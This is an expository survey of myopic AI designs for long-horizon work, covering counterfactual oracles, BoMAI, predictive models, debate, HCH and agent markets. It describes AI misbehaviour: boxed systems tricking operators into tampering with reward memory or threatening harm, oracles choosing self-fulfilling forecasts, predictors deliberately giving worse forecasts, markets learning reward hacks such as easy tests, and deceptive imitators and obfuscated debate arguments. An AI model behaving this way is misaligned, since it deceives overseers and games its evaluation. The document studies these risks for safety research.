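A counterfactual oracle can write a plan of any length, but when an erasure hides the plan, nobody can follow it, so the automatic system has no result to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. The team can sometimes turn a request for advice into a set of forecasts. For example, it could list eight experiments, ask the oracle to forecast the result of each, and arrange for the laboratory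 to run one at random after an erasure. The oracle would then do best by forecasting all eight accurately, and the team could use the forecasts to choose among the experiments. But the team would again have to think of the experiments first.

Training on erasures is also slow. If the team asks for one forecast a day and hides 1% of them, the oracle gets feedback on three or four forecasts a year. Hiding half of them would give it about 180, but the team would lose half its answers. After an erasure, the team can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might expect this and would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. If the hidden forecast was about December, the team might have to do without an answer for the rest of the year.

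A counterfactual oracle also doesn't account for how people will use its answer. If it warns that a part will fail in October, the warning is useful because the team can replace the part and prevent the failure. But if the team asks how much progress it will make by December, the oracle predicts what the team would do without seeing the forecast. Seeing it might make little difference to the team's progress, but the effect could be large for a question like "How much money will our competitors invest once we publish your estimate?"

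People can avoid some of these limits by giving non-myopic approval to a plan as soon as they read it. The oracle can then propose plans they hadn't thought of, and nobody has to wait until December. But its usefulness again depends on how well people can recognise a good plan.

### Boxed Myopic AI

An oracle could be more useful if an episode contained a whole conversation. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such a system, called Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the total reward for the current episode. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets 0 for any remaining steps.

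BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then it has already received all the rewards for that episode, so gaining power outside would not help it. But it optimises over the whole episode rather than each step separately, so it can plan ahead within the episode, for example by asking for information it will need later in the conversation.

The sealed room does limit what an episode can include. BoMAI could analyse the battery team's data and propose an experiment, but the operator would have to leave to run it and bring the results to a later episode. The operator would have to give any reward for the proposal before anyone had run the experiment.

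A human mentor helps BoMAI to learn. In some episodes the mentor chooses BoMAI's actions, and this is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from it. There is only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. In symbols, with probability 1,

lim inf (V_BoMAI − V_mentor) ≥ 0

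where V is the expected reward for an episode and the limit is over the number of episodes. For any margin, however small, BoMAI falls short of the mentor by more than that margin in only a finite number of episodes. Cohen and colleagues suspect that it would do far better than any human, because people fail to draw many of the conclusions that their observations support. If the operator supplied enough relevant data, for instance, BoMAI might propose groundbreaking cancer research even if the mentor knew little about cancer. They do not prove this.

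The theorem assumes that BoMAI starts with a set of possible world models that includes the true one, and a set of possible mentors that includes the real mentor. The sets have to be enormous to guarantee this, and could include everything a computer can calculate. BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives, so nobody could run the algorithm. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable" and offer it as a theoretical model for practical systems to approximate.

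The safety proof needs a further assumption, because BoMAI could learn the wrong model of where its reward comes from. It might model its reward as the number the operator types, or as the number stored in the computer's memory. Both models fit all the evidence if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But the model based on memory could give BoMAI a reason to trick the operator into having someone alter the memory later.

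Cohen and colleagues discourage this by making BoMAI favour models that use little memory during an episode. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens. Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which BoMAI's actions affect its reward through the outside world needs more memory than the true model. If so, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as the penalty on memory increases.

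In a later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked for evidence that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They took ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard and found the smallest neural network that performed above the median on each. These networks were mostly larger for tasks with more variables. Networks for tasks with two to four variables had 8 to 24 units in their widest layer, while those for the two tasks with 24 variables had 400 and 1,600.

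This is weak support, as they acknowledge. One of the two largest networks was four times the size of the other, although their tasks had the same number of variables, so a task's difficulty matters as well as its size. None of the comparisons was between a model of a room and a model of the same room plus the world outside.

The result about performance is also weaker than "human-level" might suggest. It compares the reward that BoMAI and the mentor earn in the room, and gives no useful limit on how long BoMAI takes to catch up. If the operator can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, the reward favours convincing answers. Cohen and colleagues think people could work around this, because they can experiment freely with a system that has no goals outside the room. After discovering that one proposal was wrong, a team could ask BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against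 a new one, and gradually become better judges. This could work well for an argument whose flaws are visible once someone points them out, but less well for a plan whose flaws appear only when people try it.

They also consider whether BoMAI might threaten to cause a disaster outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator's later actions, so the operator could prevent the disaster by doing nothing after leaving. That answer is reasonable, but an operator who has to ignore what happened in the room gets no useful work out of the episode.

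### Predicting people instead of rewarding answers

A language model trained to predict text is already close to an oracle. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider a model that only predicts what a set of "cameras" would show, where a camera can be any data source, such as a website. They assume the model is myopic, meaning it makes each prediction as accurate as possible, even when a worse one would make later predictions easier.

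Such a model can supply long-term planning without doing any for itself. People could show it evidence that a researcher has started a project and ask it to predict what the researcher will have written a year later. To answer accurately, the model has to work out what would happen during the year. The battery team could then ask one question instead of going through many rounds. They would still need to do the laboratory work, because the model would have to guess the result of every experiment, and its predicted report could describe a discovery that is not real.

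Hubinger and colleagues argue that this approach could be competitive. When they wrote, most of the computing power for a language model went into learning to predict text, and they guessed that later training mostly drew out abilities the model already had. If so, developers could get similar abilities at little extra cost by carefully choosing what to ask the model to predict. A model can also produce plans by predicting people who plan.

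They restrict the model to predicting humans, because a prediction of what a dangerous AI would write could itself be dangerous. This limits performance, but they hope the model could do anything that a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years, which they call the "max human" level. They accept that agents beyond this level would do better. They hope that the first AI systems to transform the world will fall below it, and that people can use predictors to make later systems safe.

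An agent could also have an advantage below that level if it managed its time and attention better than a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues reply that a good predictor has to manage these too, since nobody could predict tomorrow's forum posts by simulating the entire world in equal detail. A predictor also uses some of its capacity on details that don't matter to the user, such as which synonym a writer will choose. Hubinger and colleagues expect this handicap to be small, and people could reduce it by specifying the style they want.

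The argument about cost has held up less well. R1, for example, gained much of its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues said their approach would be less competitive if such training turned a model into something other than a predictor, because developers would then have to stop or substantially change that training. A pure predictor might still match an agent on some work, but developers can no longer count on prediction alone to give it nearly all of a leading model's abilities.

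Asking for better work also makes the predictions less trustworthy. A brilliant year of battery research is unlikely, so if people show the model evidence of one, it might infer that an AI did the work and predict what that AI would write. It might even infer that its data come from a simulation whose owners can make anything happen next. Hubinger and colleagues think people can reduce this risk by keeping their requests plausible, which also means asking for less impressive results. They doubt that careful questions alone can solve the simulation problem, and expect that developers would have to inspect the model's internal workings.

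Their evidence on forecasting is out of date. They cite work in which models similar to GPT-2 predicted world events less accurately than groups of human experts. At the time, this result showed that the approach was possible, but it is weak evidence of how well a current model would forecast.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a system to explain people's behaviour rather than imitate it. This "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. It would have no goals to pursue in the world. The paper suggests using it to help scientists, check the actions of less trustworthy agents and help people build more capable AI safely.

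They argue that a system can design experiments without being an agent, because people can use its probabilities to calculate which experiment they would learn the most from. Suppose the battery team has two equally likely theories of why its cells fail. Experiment A has a 90% chance of a positive result if the first theory is true and a 10% chance if the second is. For experiment B, the chances are 60% and 40%. On average, A would provide about 0.53 bits of information about which theory is true and B about 0.03, so the team should run A.

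This method chooses the experiment that is most informative now, so it can undervalue preparation, like the greedy planners discussed earlier. Building a new instrument provides no information until someone uses it, so the team would have to ask about the instrument and the later experiments as a single plan. A Scientist AI could in principle compare such plans, but somebody has to propose them, and the number of possible plans grows quickly with their length.

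Bengio and colleagues claim that more computing power would make a Scientist AI both safer and more accurate, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. If they are right, the system would not face the usual trade-off between safety and performance on questions of fact. But this is a research plan, and they support its usefulness with argument rather than measured results. Also, when a Scientist AI checks an agent's actions, the agent still does the long-horizon work.

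### When a forecast changes the outcome

People often ask about the future so they can do something about it, and an oracle with a short horizon can exploit this. Suppose a bank has a 70% chance of surviving the year if the oracle says nothing or predicts survival. If the oracle predicts failure, customers will withdraw their money and the bank will have a 99% chance of failing. An oracle rewarded for being right will predict failure, even if it doesn't care about later episodes, because making that prediction gives it a 99% chance of being right, compared with 70% for predicting survival.

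*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that the danger increases when the oracle has a lot of freedom in phrasing its answer. People who ask about future risks want the opposite kind of prediction, one that leads them to prevent what it describes.

A counterfactual oracle would predict that the bank will survive. It receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and in that case the bank has a 70% chance of survival whatever the oracle writes. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two copies of the world, a real one in which people read the answer and a counterfactual one in which nobody does. The reward depends only on the counterfactual copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the real one.

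In the version from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only in the world model the oracle plans with, so users would never lose an answer. The quality of the forecasts would then depend on how well this model describes a world in which nobody reads them, and there would be no real erasures to test the forecasts directly. Bengio and colleagues likewise suggest asking a Scientist AI what would happen if it did not exist or could not affect the world. They would add a second copy of the system to block any answer likely to have unacceptable effects, such as a forecast that could swing an election.

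A low-bandwidth oracle does not have this protection, since people always read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking it only questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. The bank question fails this test, because the best answer is "survive" if the oracle stays silent but "fail" if it speaks. To tell which questions are safe, people would need to know roughly how their reactions would change the result.

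Hubinger and colleagues consider training a predictor that ignores the effects of its own predictions. They are unsure whether ordinary training would favour such a model, and they think it would be extremely difficult to control how a model reasons about its own influence.

All these remedies leave some useful work undone. A long-horizon agent at a central bank could look for the announcement most likely to keep customers calm. People could ask a counterfactual oracle how customers would react to a given announcement, but only if the bank would make that announcement after an erasure. The oracle can't publish whatever forecast would do the most good. Many people would probably accept that loss, because the ability to choose forecasts for their effects could easily be used to cause a panic.

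### Can separate episodes cooperate?

An oracle might also help its successors without caring about them, by giving a slightly worse answer today that leads people to ask easier questions tomorrow. This looks like a bad choice for an oracle that counts only today's reward, unless it believes that earlier oracles made the same choice for the same reason.

*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with the button game, where pressing a button adds 1 to the current episode's reward and subtracts 10 from the next episode's. An agent that expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does considers only two possibilities. If both press, it gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if neither does, it gets 0, so it doesn't press. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning superrational.

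Uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose a press instead takes away 10 points in every episode after the thousandth, and an agent does not know which episode it is in. If it assumes that the others will choose as it does, it will not press if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past episode 1,000.

Hiding answers does not prevent this. When a counterfactual oracle's answer is hidden, that answer can't affect its reward, but people have already read most of its predecessors' answers. If those answers led people to ask easier questions, the oracle benefits. A superrational oracle might therefore give answers that lead people to ask its successors easier questions.

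Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent never cooperates with copies of itself and never doubts which episode it is in. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, comes close. An agent using it would know that pressing the button could not change what its predecessor had done. But such an agent might replace itself with one that reasons differently, because cooperators do better in many situations. Xu and Hubinger also mention Armstrong's ideas for oracles that reject all deals of this kind, and suggest that BoMAI might avoid the problem because it plans with only its single most probable model of the world. A commenter replied that this would not help if BoMAI thought it was probably in a simulation.

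Another commenter argued that ordinary reinforcement learning should teach agents not to cooperate in this way, since it reinforces whichever individual action brings more reward. Selecting whole agents by their overall results might instead favor cooperation. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested both kinds of training on agents that played a prisoner's dilemma against their past selves.

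| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but reduces the reward at the next step by 1. A myopic agent should always defect and earn −0.5 a step, while an agent that always cooperates earns 0. With the discount factor set to 0, the standard algorithm REINFORCE learned to defect, as its designers intended.

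The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate with their future selves, even though each one still learned only from immediate rewards. An agent that happened to cooperate on one step was more likely to have cooperated on the previous step, so it earned more and the method copied it.

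Q-learning could fail without any such selection. In three of five runs, its agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it mostly compared cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, with defecting after defection, which earns −0.5. It saw the other two cases too rarely to learn that defecting is always better in the short run. This misleading correlation in the data produced the cooperation without any sophisticated reasoning about copies.

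Krueger and colleagues ran a similar test on a simple predictor, which is closer to an oracle. It had to predict two random numbers that both averaged 0, so the best forecast for each was 0. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other would stop varying at the next step and become easy to predict. Ordinary training produced honest forecasts, but with population-based training, many predictors learned to give a worse forecast now to make the next one easier.

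They could largely prevent this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its sacrifice. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, though agents in some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news site, where recommendations changed readers' interests and affected which readers came back. Population-based training made that system more accurate at predicting clicks, but it also changed the readers faster.

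The models were very small, and the researchers designed the tests so that sacrificing reward now would bring more later. The results still show how a developer could end up with a non-myopic system by accident. A company might train its oracle on one question at a time, then keep whichever version performs best over several months of use. That choice would favour any version whose answers made later questions easier. To avoid this, the company would have to compare versions on questions that earlier answers could not have influenced, and give up some of what it could learn from months of real use.

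## Can a group of myopic agents plan ahead in principle?

People who use an oracle still have to break a long project into questions. A group of agents could take over that job, with some members dividing the work and others doing the pieces. The two main designs researchers have studied are a tree, whose members answer one another's questions, and a market, whose members pay one another for the right to act. In theory, both can produce long-range plans by combining short tasks. It is much less clear whether the resulting system is still myopic in the sense that matters for safety.

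### A tree of short jobs

In HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), each person has a limited time, say an hour, to answer a question and can pass parts of it to copies of themselves. Dividing a hard task into parts that a person can manage is called factored cognition, a term that *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) credits to the research organisation Ought.

Suppose a city wants trams running in ten years and asks what it has to do first. A small tree might look like this:

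- What does the city have to do first, and by when?
  - How long does it take to test new trams? *One year.*
  - How long after an order do trams arrive? *Four years.*
  - What does the city have to settle before it orders them? *The route, which takes three years.*
    - How long did other cities take to settle a route? *About three years.*

The person at the top subtracts one, four and three years from ten and replies that the city has to start work on the route within two years. That work brings no benefit until the trams run eight years later, so an unaided agent with a short horizon would have no reason to start it. Nobody in the tree does anything harder than look up a figure or subtract, but the plan depends on someone thinking to ask what has to come before the order.

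Deep trees are far too big to run. If everyone asks five subquestions and the tree has ten levels below the top, it contains about 12 million people. At an hour each, that is roughly 6,000 years of full-time work for one question.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train a model to approximate such a tree without ever running all of it. They call it iterated amplification:

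1. A human expert takes a question and divides it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions, and the expert combines their answers.
3. The model learns to predict the expert's final answer directly from the original question.
4. The expert repeats the process with the improved model.

At first the model's answers are useless, so the expert answers easy questions alone and the model learns to copy the expert's answers. The expert can then use the model's answers to work out slightly harder questions, which the model learns to answer next. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree that the model can imitate in a single answer. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for a human who answers questions with access to a model M, and calls training M to imitate Amp(M) "imitative amplification".

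This training has a short horizon because it compares each answer with a target that already exists, so it doesn't have to wait for results from the trams. Christiano and colleagues use a similar example, a choice between two designs for a transit system. Training on real results there would mean waiting ten years for each new piece of data. Their tree divides the choice into questions about usefulness, cost and risk, and then into questions about matters such as current journeys and the cost of comparable projects. The expert applies their own values when combining the answers, for instance in deciding how much an early cost matters compared with a later one.

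The group doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of the model working together do only 10% better than one copy, their answer is still a better training target than the model's own, so training can continue.

To see whether the process is stable, Christiano and colleagues tried it on five computational puzzles, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the expert. In one puzzle, a table showed where each of 64 items would move on every turn, and the model had to find where an item would be after up to 63 turns. To look 32 turns ahead, the algorithm split the problem into finding where the item would be after 16 turns, then where it would be 16 turns after that. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. The algorithm had to demonstrate 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per puzzle,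 whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But each puzzle had a known decomposition, so the experiments are no evidence that people can divide up real work this way.

### How much can a judge with little time settle?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a related method, debate, in which two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and each agent aims only to win. The agents may plan several statements ahead, so debate is myopic only in that nothing after the verdict matters to them.

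Irving and colleagues measured the power of this arrangement with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing time or memory they need. They replaced the human with a polynomial-time judge, meaning an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

| Help for the judge | What the judge can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Problems the judge can solve alone | P |
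| One agent, who offers a solution | Problems whose solutions the judge can check | NP |
| Two debaters who play optimally | Problems that a computer could solve with polynomial memory, however long it took | PSPACE |

PSPACE is a very large class of problems. It includes playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and predicting the state of a system after an exponential number of steps, provided the state stays small enough to write down.

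The second example shows how a judge can settle a question about the distant future. Suppose Alice claims to know the state of a machine after a million steps, and Bob disagrees. Alice has to give the state halfway through. If her final answer is wrong, there must be a mistake in the first half or the second, and Bob points out which. She then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If Alice told the truth from the start, there is no mistake for Bob to find.

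Amplification can also solve the problems in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve through either games of polynomial length, as in debate, or recursion of polynomial depth, as in a question tree. Irving and colleagues therefore expect the two methods to have similar capabilities in theory. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge need not examine much of the debate. For any problem that an efficient debate can settle, the number of queries the judge makes to the transcript needs to grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

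Irving and colleagues also describe a more myopic version, in which a new pair of agents makes each pair of statements. A later agent then has no reason to defend a lie told by an earlier one on the same side. But the judge has to score statements in the middle of a debate, which can be much harder than picking a winner at the end. An amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes. An overseer who gives approval one step at a time faces the same difficulty.

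### What the proofs assume away

Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". Optimal play requires a debater to always find the best possible argument, which for many problems in PSPACE would take more computation than anyone will ever have. The theorem shows that a judge's limited time need not limit what a system can do, but not that a trainable system could do the debaters' part. Likewise, HCH has the full power of the theorem only if someone can fill an exponentially large tree.

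The proofs also assume a judge who never makes a mistake. If a plan depends on 100 separate answers and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. People can check one another's work, but that makes the tree larger.

Chance causes a problem, especially for long-range plans. The midpoint method works for a machine whose every step is determined by the last. But suppose a project depends on 20 fair coin flips, and Alice says that every flip will come up heads. Heads is plausible for each flip, so a judge who looks at one step has no reason to object, even though the chance of 20 heads is about one in a million. Irving and colleagues point out that the theorem still holds if the random numbers are fixed beforehand, but they doubt that real agents could learn the resulting debate.

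Debates between human players revealed a further problem. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater presents a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can find. The honest debater can say that something must be wrong, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. A judge who picks one of 100 steps to examine will probably miss the flaw. The problem disappears if we assume optimal play, because an optimal debater would always find the mistake.

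Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have published two partial answers. Their "doubly-efficient debate" of 2023 lets an honest debater win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more, and it also works for systems that involve chance. It applies to questions that can be answered by a computation of reasonable length whose steps a human could check, and for many open-ended questions nobody knows of such a computation.

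In "prover-estimator debate" (2025), one agent, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then has to show that an estimate is wrong. If an honest estimator can't locate a flaw, it can spread its doubt over all the subclaims, and a prover that can't locate the flaw either can't exploit this. The guarantee assumes, roughly, that small changes in the estimates make little difference to the conclusion. A long chain of necessary steps violates that assumption. With 100 steps, raising the estimate for each from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that the whole chain is sound from 37% to 90%. Plans that fail if any one part fails have this structure, so the problem is far from solved for long-range planning.

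### A market in which agents sell their results

In a tree, people have to judge what will be useful later, but agents in a market can learn this from the prices others pay. In 1985 John Holland proposed an early version called the "bucket brigade", in which agents bid for the right to act and the winner pays its bid to the previous winner. In 1996 Eric Baum observed that an agent should bid the total reward the group can expect if that agent acts now and the group acts optimally afterwards. His system, Hayek, also introduced new agents and removed any that ran out of money.

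According to Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, nobody had proved that bidding schemes like these would maximise the reward of the whole group. They designed one for which they could prove that the best outcome for the group is an equilibrium. Each agent can make one kind of change to the state of the world. At every step the agents bid, the highest bidder acts, and it then sells the new state to the next winner. The winner's payoff is

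reward now + γ × highest bid at the next step − second-highest bid now

where γ is the discount factor. Losing bidders get 0. The winner pays the second-highest bid because, in a single auction of this kind, an agent can never do better than to bid exactly what winning is worth to it.

Suppose a laboratory could earn 20 from a finished result. A builder must first make an instrument, which costs 2. An experimenter then uses it to collect data, which costs 3, and an analyst turns the data into the result. Alternatively, a consultant can take a job at the first step, which pays 5 and ends the episode. There are two identical copies of each agent, and γ is 1.

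| Step | State for sale | Winner | Immediate reward | Price at the next step | Winning bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty laboratory | Builder | −2 | 17 | 15 |
| 2 | Instrument | Experimenter | −3 | 20 | 17 |
| 3 | Data | Analyst | 20 | None | 20 |

The table is easiest to follow from the bottom. Data are worth 20 to an analyst, so both analysts bid 20. An experimenter who expects to sell data for 20 will pay up to 17 for an instrument, and a builder who expects to sell an instrument for 17 will pay up to 15 for the empty laboratory. The consultant bids 5 and loses. The group earns 15, three times what the small job pays.

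No agent looks further than its next sale. A fully myopic agent, choosing by immediate reward, would compare −2 with 5 and take the small job. The builder makes the better choice because the price of an instrument already reflects the analyst's 20 minus the experimenter's cost. Each winner pays what its copy bid, so competition reduces every agent's profit to zero, and builders must be willing to work without profit.

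The agents can't start with the right prices. Until someone buys an instrument, a builder has no reason to expect better than a loss of 2, so the consultant keeps winning. The 20 appears only after agents have built an instrument, collected data and produced a result. Its value then moves back one sale at a time, first into the price of data and then into the price of an instrument. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, agents drew their bids at random from learned distributions, so an agent that usually lost would occasionally win. A longer chain requires more of these lucky wins in a row before any agent learns that the chain is worthwhile.

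Chang and colleagues prove that if every agent bids as Baum suggested, none can gain by changing only its own bid (a Nash equilibrium), and the group acts optimally. In a task of fixed length, this is also the only equilibrium that survives when the agents repeatedly rule out bids that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. As with ideal approval, the proof works backwards from the last step.

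The copies keep prices accurate. If only one experimenter wanted an instrument, it could bid 1,000, win and pay 0, because there would be no other bid. If the builder received the highest bid, it would wrongly learn that instruments are worth 1,000, creating a market bubble. If the builder received only what the experimenter paid, it would get nothing and stop building. A second experimenter that bids 17 solves both problems, because the first then has to pay 17 and the builder receives 17.

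Bad equilibria remain possible without such competition. If an agent whose action is worth 1 bids 100, and an agent whose action is worth 2 bids 0, neither can gain by changing its bid. The first already wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to win. Copies make this less likely, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that learning will reach the good equilibrium.

Chang and colleagues tested this in a row of six positions where the only reward was 0.8 for reaching the far end within 20 steps. Groups without copies failed to find the best policy. In some of these groups, bids fell almost to 0, and in others the agent that moved away from the goal outbid the one that moved towards it. Groups with copies learned best when each winner received exactly what the next winner paid.

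In a larger test, the agents were three ready-made skills: opening a door, reaching a green goal and reaching a blue goal. When the researchers moved the reward from the green goal to the blue one, the market adapted faster than a single ordinary agent choosing among the same skills. Another market learned which two of six operations would straighten a distorted image of a digit, averaging 0.933 out of a possible 1. These results are encouraging for the mechanism, but the researchers ran each experiment only three or five times, and none of the tasks is much like a long project.

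The agents' myopia may even help the group plan ahead. Two copies that cared about later auctions could take turns winning at low prices, as Farquhar and colleagues expected their ordinary bidders to do. An instrument might then sell for 1 instead of 17, and the builder would stop building.

### Is the group still myopic?

Every agent in the laboratory has a short horizon, but the laboratory gives up 5 now for a larger reward two steps later. A similar market would also pass up the reward in the button game. Suppose each episode also gives a reward of 20 for other work, so the right to act always has value. Pressing the button would earn the agent 1 but lower the next bidder's offer by 10, so the agent does not press it until the last episode, when there is no next bidder. This is the best long-horizon policy, and Xu and Hubinger hoped that a myopic agent would not follow it.

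The market would learn multi-step reward hacks in the same way. In the earlier example of writing tests and then code, a programmer would pay 1.0 for easy tests and 0.6 for thorough ones, so an agent that writes easy tests could outbid one that writes thorough tests by 1.1 to 0.7. Ordinary training favours the easy tests because of the same two figures. A developer who makes every agent myopic but lets prices pass the value of real outcomes back to earlier steps is therefore doing long-horizon training again.

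HCH avoids this because its members estimate the value of an early step rather than receive payments that depend on what happens later. But their estimates can be wrong. Suppose everyone in the tree believes the laboratory's result will earn only 6. The long project then seems to be worth 6 − 3 − 2 = 1, so they recommend the small job. Adding more people won't help if they share the mistake. The market's agents would eventually discover the 20, whether or not it came from a reward hack.

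### The dispute over imitating HCH

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2021) proposed using a single model instead of a group. ("Prosaic" here means using current machine learning methods.) The model would aim to produce the answer closest to the one HCH would give. It could use all its intelligence to reason about the distant future, but only to work out what HCH would say. Hubinger thought such a model could do jobs that need long-range planning, such as running a company, and would never have a reason to deceive anyone. Xu and Hubinger had explained earlier that a myopic imitator would never imitate badly now to make its later imitation easier.

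Eliezer Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher, objected that the work itself is far-sighted, no matter which parts do it. His example was designing a system of molecular machines whose effects would unfold over hours and days. A commenter, TekhneMakre, read this as a kind of conservation law, in which if a plan succeeds in having specific distant effects, something must have reasoned about those effects. Yudkowsky endorsed that reading. Hubinger also agreed, but said it did not count against his proposal, because the tree was only the thing to imitate.

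Another commenter, johnswentworth, thought the real disagreement was about whether a myopic solver can solve a problem that inherently requires a long view. He expected Yudkowsky to say that this approach merely shifted the long view to HCH, which would then be either dangerous or, more likely, not capable enough.

The laboratory auction partly supports both positions. Suppose developers train one model to name the agent that would win each auction, and score each answer immediately. In the empty laboratory, the model names the builder. It gains nothing from the 20 that arrives later, so a myopic model has solved a problem that requires a long view, as Hubinger claimed was possible. But the answer is right only because the auction, or the model itself, has determined what an instrument will be worth, so his critics are right that planning still takes place.

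The imitator also copies the market's faults, so if the market favours easy tests, a model that predicts it will too. A commenter called dxu pointed out more generally that a model that accurately imitates a deceptive process will be deceptive. Hubinger replied that this was obviously true, and that the solution was to imitate something that would not deceive anyone. He proposed imitating HCH, which is far too inefficient to run directly. In his proposal, the safety comes from HCH, imitation makes it practical, and myopia is meant to stop the imitator from adding dangers of its own.

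They still disagreed about whether it would. dxu, giving what he took to be Yudkowsky's view, argued that deception comes from the same reasoning about consequences that makes a planner useful, and that no simple filter can separate them. Ngo asked why a model trained to imitate HCH would not just acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do the long-term planning anyway. Hubinger conceded that training on imitation alone would probably produce a model with the wrong goal. His plan also required a test for whether a model belonged to the safe, myopic class and a training method that would keep it there, and he presented both as things researchers still had to develop. The auction can't settle this question, because it shows which answers earn a high score but not what goals a model would form while learning to give them.

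Both sides doubted that HCH would be powerful enough. Yudkowsky expected schemes based on it to fail long before they reached the most ambitious tasks, and johnswentworth expected HCH to do worse than the same people doing ordinary research. Hubinger agreed that it was probably too weak, and suggested replacing it with a stronger objective that a myopic model could still pursue safely. In imitative generalisation, for example, the model looks for the hypothesis that scores highest when its plausibility, as judged by HCH, is multiplied by how well it predicts the data. Suppose HCH considers it ten times more plausible that the laboratory's result will earn 6 than 20, but records of similar sales are fifty times more likely if the true figure is 20. The model would then choose 20, which scores five times as high as 6. This corrects the tree's mistake without rewarding anyone for later outcomes,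 but only if suitable records already exist.

Hubinger also pointed to a decision theory as proof that a safe imitator is at least possible. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes a version of causal decision theory designed to rule out deception while preserving as much competence as possible. Before choosing an action, the agent assumes that the action won't influence other agents' decisions or its own later ones, so it has no reason to deceive people.

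The same assumption makes an LCDT agent bad at anything that depends on how others respond. An LCDT builder would expect the next bidder to offer the same price whether or not there was an instrument to sell, so it would see only the cost of 2 and never build. If a person gives the agent its reward, the agent assumes it can't affect the reward, so every policy looks equally good. Imitation avoids some of this, because a target answer can stay the same whatever the imitator does. But HCH consists of people who respond to one another, and one commenter doubted that an LCDT agent could simulate them without treating them as agents too and so misjudging their reactions. Hubinger did not expect the final solution to look much like LCDT, partly because LCDT requires a specification of what counts as an agent.

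## How well have groups of short-task agents performed?

Nobody can build a full HCH tree, but researchers have divided long tasks among people and language models on a smaller scale. Most of these experiments test whether a task can be divided. They provide little evidence about whether myopically trained agents could do the pieces, because the recent ones use general-purpose models, often trained with reinforcement learning over many steps, so a model with a long optimisation horizon may be dividing the work, doing it, or both. The main exception is an OpenAI project on summarising books, which trained its model on one short piece at a time.

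### Ten minutes each

In autumn 2018, 103 volunteers tried to solve mathematical programming problems in relay. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes the experiment, which grew out of research on factored cognition at Ought. Each player had ten minutes on a problem before handing the notes and unfinished code to someone who had never seen them. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The group started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four.

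That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, which would often have been enough for one person to solve it. But the players spread their time unevenly, and 15 of the problems had five or fewer players. The players also had little practice working this way. Goldhaber and Evans think the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, but they did not compare the two rigorously.

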